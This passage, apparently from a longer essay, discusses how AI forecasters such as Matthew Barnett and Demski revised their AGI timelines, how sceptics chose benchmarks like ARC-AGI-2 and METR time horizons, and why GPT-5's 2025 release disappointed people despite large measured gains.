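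Models' uneven abilities also make it doubtful that they cross into human-level reasoning at a single point. GPT-4o scored near the top of the human range on verbal comprehension and near the bottom on reasoning about pictures.

### Why people changed their minds

The reasons people give for revising their forecasts show how much those forecasts depend on things other than benchmark scores. In *Updating my AI timelines* (December 2022), written soon after ChatGPT appeared, Matthew Barnett explained why he now expected AI to transform the world sooner. He gave a median date of 2047, and a most likely date of around 2035, for AI that would make the world economy grow by more than 30% in a year or have a comparable effect.

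Barnett had thought that models would struggle to reason reliably through long sequences, because one mistake can ruin everything that follows. Using ChatGPT persuaded him that this was much less of a problem than he had believed, and that such reasoning was about as hard for models as summarising a document or following a plot. But he attributed his change of mind to his own earlier ignorance, not to major new abilities in GPT-3.5. He had tried several GPT-3 models before but was never good at prompting them, and their replies were often incoherent when he tried to make them write dialogue.

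ChatGPT convinced Barnett that GPT-3 had been better than he thought, not that models had suddenly become different in kind. The prompting experiments described earlier support him, since adding a single sentence greatly improved one model's answers.

A reader of his post also thought the models had improved. In one of the reader's puzzles, two people throw rocks at a window at the same time and it shatters. The model must say whether the window would have shattered if one of them had not thrown. Text-davinci-002 gave nonsensical answers to such questions about half the time, while ChatGPT handled them well. But others later got the older model to answer a similar question correctly, so the difference is weak evidence of a new ability.

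Most of Barnett's other reasons had little to do with models' existing abilities. He had built a forecasting model that gave a median of 2037, and he now thought that companies might soon spend $10 billion to $100 billion on training. He expected regulation to delay AI by 3 to 10 years instead of 20. He also gave some weight to the fact that almost everyone else was moving towards earlier dates, even after allowing for a bandwagon effect. If many forecasters do the same, a few changes of mind can spread through the group and look like a lot of independent evidence.

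Demski is unusually open about this kind of influence. He says he expected superintelligence, meaning AI that can do almost anything better than people, to be decades away after talking with Benson-Tilsen and only years away after talking with people who expected it soon. During their debate, he lowered his probability for 2030 from about 50% to 30% after working out what would have to happen first, without any new test result. One or two more changes in training would have to produce AI capable of major research advances, or larger models would have to reach that level before the money for scaling ran out around 2028.

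Sceptics also rely on impressions. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* calls the models of 2025 "somewhat better" than those of two years before, but bases this judgement on casual observation and intuition, as it acknowledges. On METR's original tasks, the time horizon grew sevenfold between GPT-4 and o1, in less than two years. Both descriptions could be true, because nobody has shown how a sevenfold longer horizon translates into intelligence.

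The post's better argument is that slow progress on problems that people find easy and models cannot solve would be evidence against AGI arriving very soon. It uses such problems because nobody can measure intelligence directly. Its examples were o3's 3% score on ARC-AGI-2 and the smaller o4-mini's inability to play hangman. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2. By the post's own standard, that is evidence for the opposing view, though only on one of the tasks it chose.

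Another sceptic, commenting on the Demski and Benson-Tilsen debate, thought that models' main weakness was acting independently, and said a high-school student would run a vending-machine business better than Claude. He said he would change his mind about AGI arriving soon if models' time horizons on realistic software tasks passed 8 to 16 hours. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours. METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work, so he could reasonably deny that models had met his condition. Still, his threshold makes it much easier to see what the remaining disagreement is about.

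### Why GPT-5 disappointed people

Impressions of a model can differ widely from its measured performance, as they did when GPT-5 was released in August 2025. Among the reactions Obsolete collected, *New Scientist* reported "modest gains" and the *Financial Times* asked whether AI was hitting a wall. Yet GPT-5's measured lead over GPT-4 was roughly as large as GPT-4's over GPT-3. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4 Turbo had solved 2.8% of the problems, and GPT-5 solved 65%. GPT-5 could also take in about twelve times as much text as GPT-4, at less than a tenth of the price per token.

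Obsolete argues that people compared GPT-4 with much older technology, but compared GPT-5 with rival models that were only a few months old. The record on Epoch AI's index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a new record-holder will typically be 3 or 4 points ahead of a model released three months earlier. GPT-5 was about 24 points ahead of GPT-4.

ChatGPT launched only four months before GPT-4, but its technology was already nearly a year old, so users saw more than a year of progress in four months. On METR's original tasks, the time horizon grew ninefold from a version of GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

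Frequent releases do not seem to fully explain why new models came to look less impressive. Companies went on to release models faster, yet 2026 brought some of the strongest reactions so far. In March, the computer scientist Donald Knuth learned that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks. He wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Quanta Magazine describes mathematicians' shock at the power of AI turning into something closer to wonder.

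These reactions fit a rival explanation, which Obsolete also discusses, that people notice when a model crosses a threshold that matters to them, such as following plain instructions. Further improvement in its answers is less striking, even if it is just as large on a capability scale. For a mathematician, a model solving an open problem is another such threshold.

Crossing a threshold is not enough to bring a public response. OpenAI had a model that followed instructions in 2021, but the public responded only when ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The convenient chat window seems to have mattered as well as the model's ability. Obsolete also expected later advances to be less transformative because models had already crossed the most important thresholds. The reactions of mathematicians in 2026 suggest that some important thresholds were still ahead, at least for specialists.

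Part of the disappointment with GPT-5 had simpler causes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had raised expectations by comparing the model to an adviser with a PhD in any subject. At the launch, OpenAI withdrew its older models without warning, and there were technical faults. Users also could not tell which of GPT-5's component models had answered them. Users whose questions went to the weaker, faster model had good reason to be unimpressed, regardless of how the stronger one scored on benchmarks.

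The two main explanations imply different reactions to GPT-5 from a person who had used no model since GPT-4 in 2023. If frequent releases hid the progress, she should have been about as impressed by GPT-5 as early ChatGPT users were by GPT-4. If thresholds matter more, her reaction should have depended on what she wanted to do. A programmer could have given GPT-5 entire code repairs that GPT-4 nearly always failed, while someone who only wanted help with emails might have noticed little difference.
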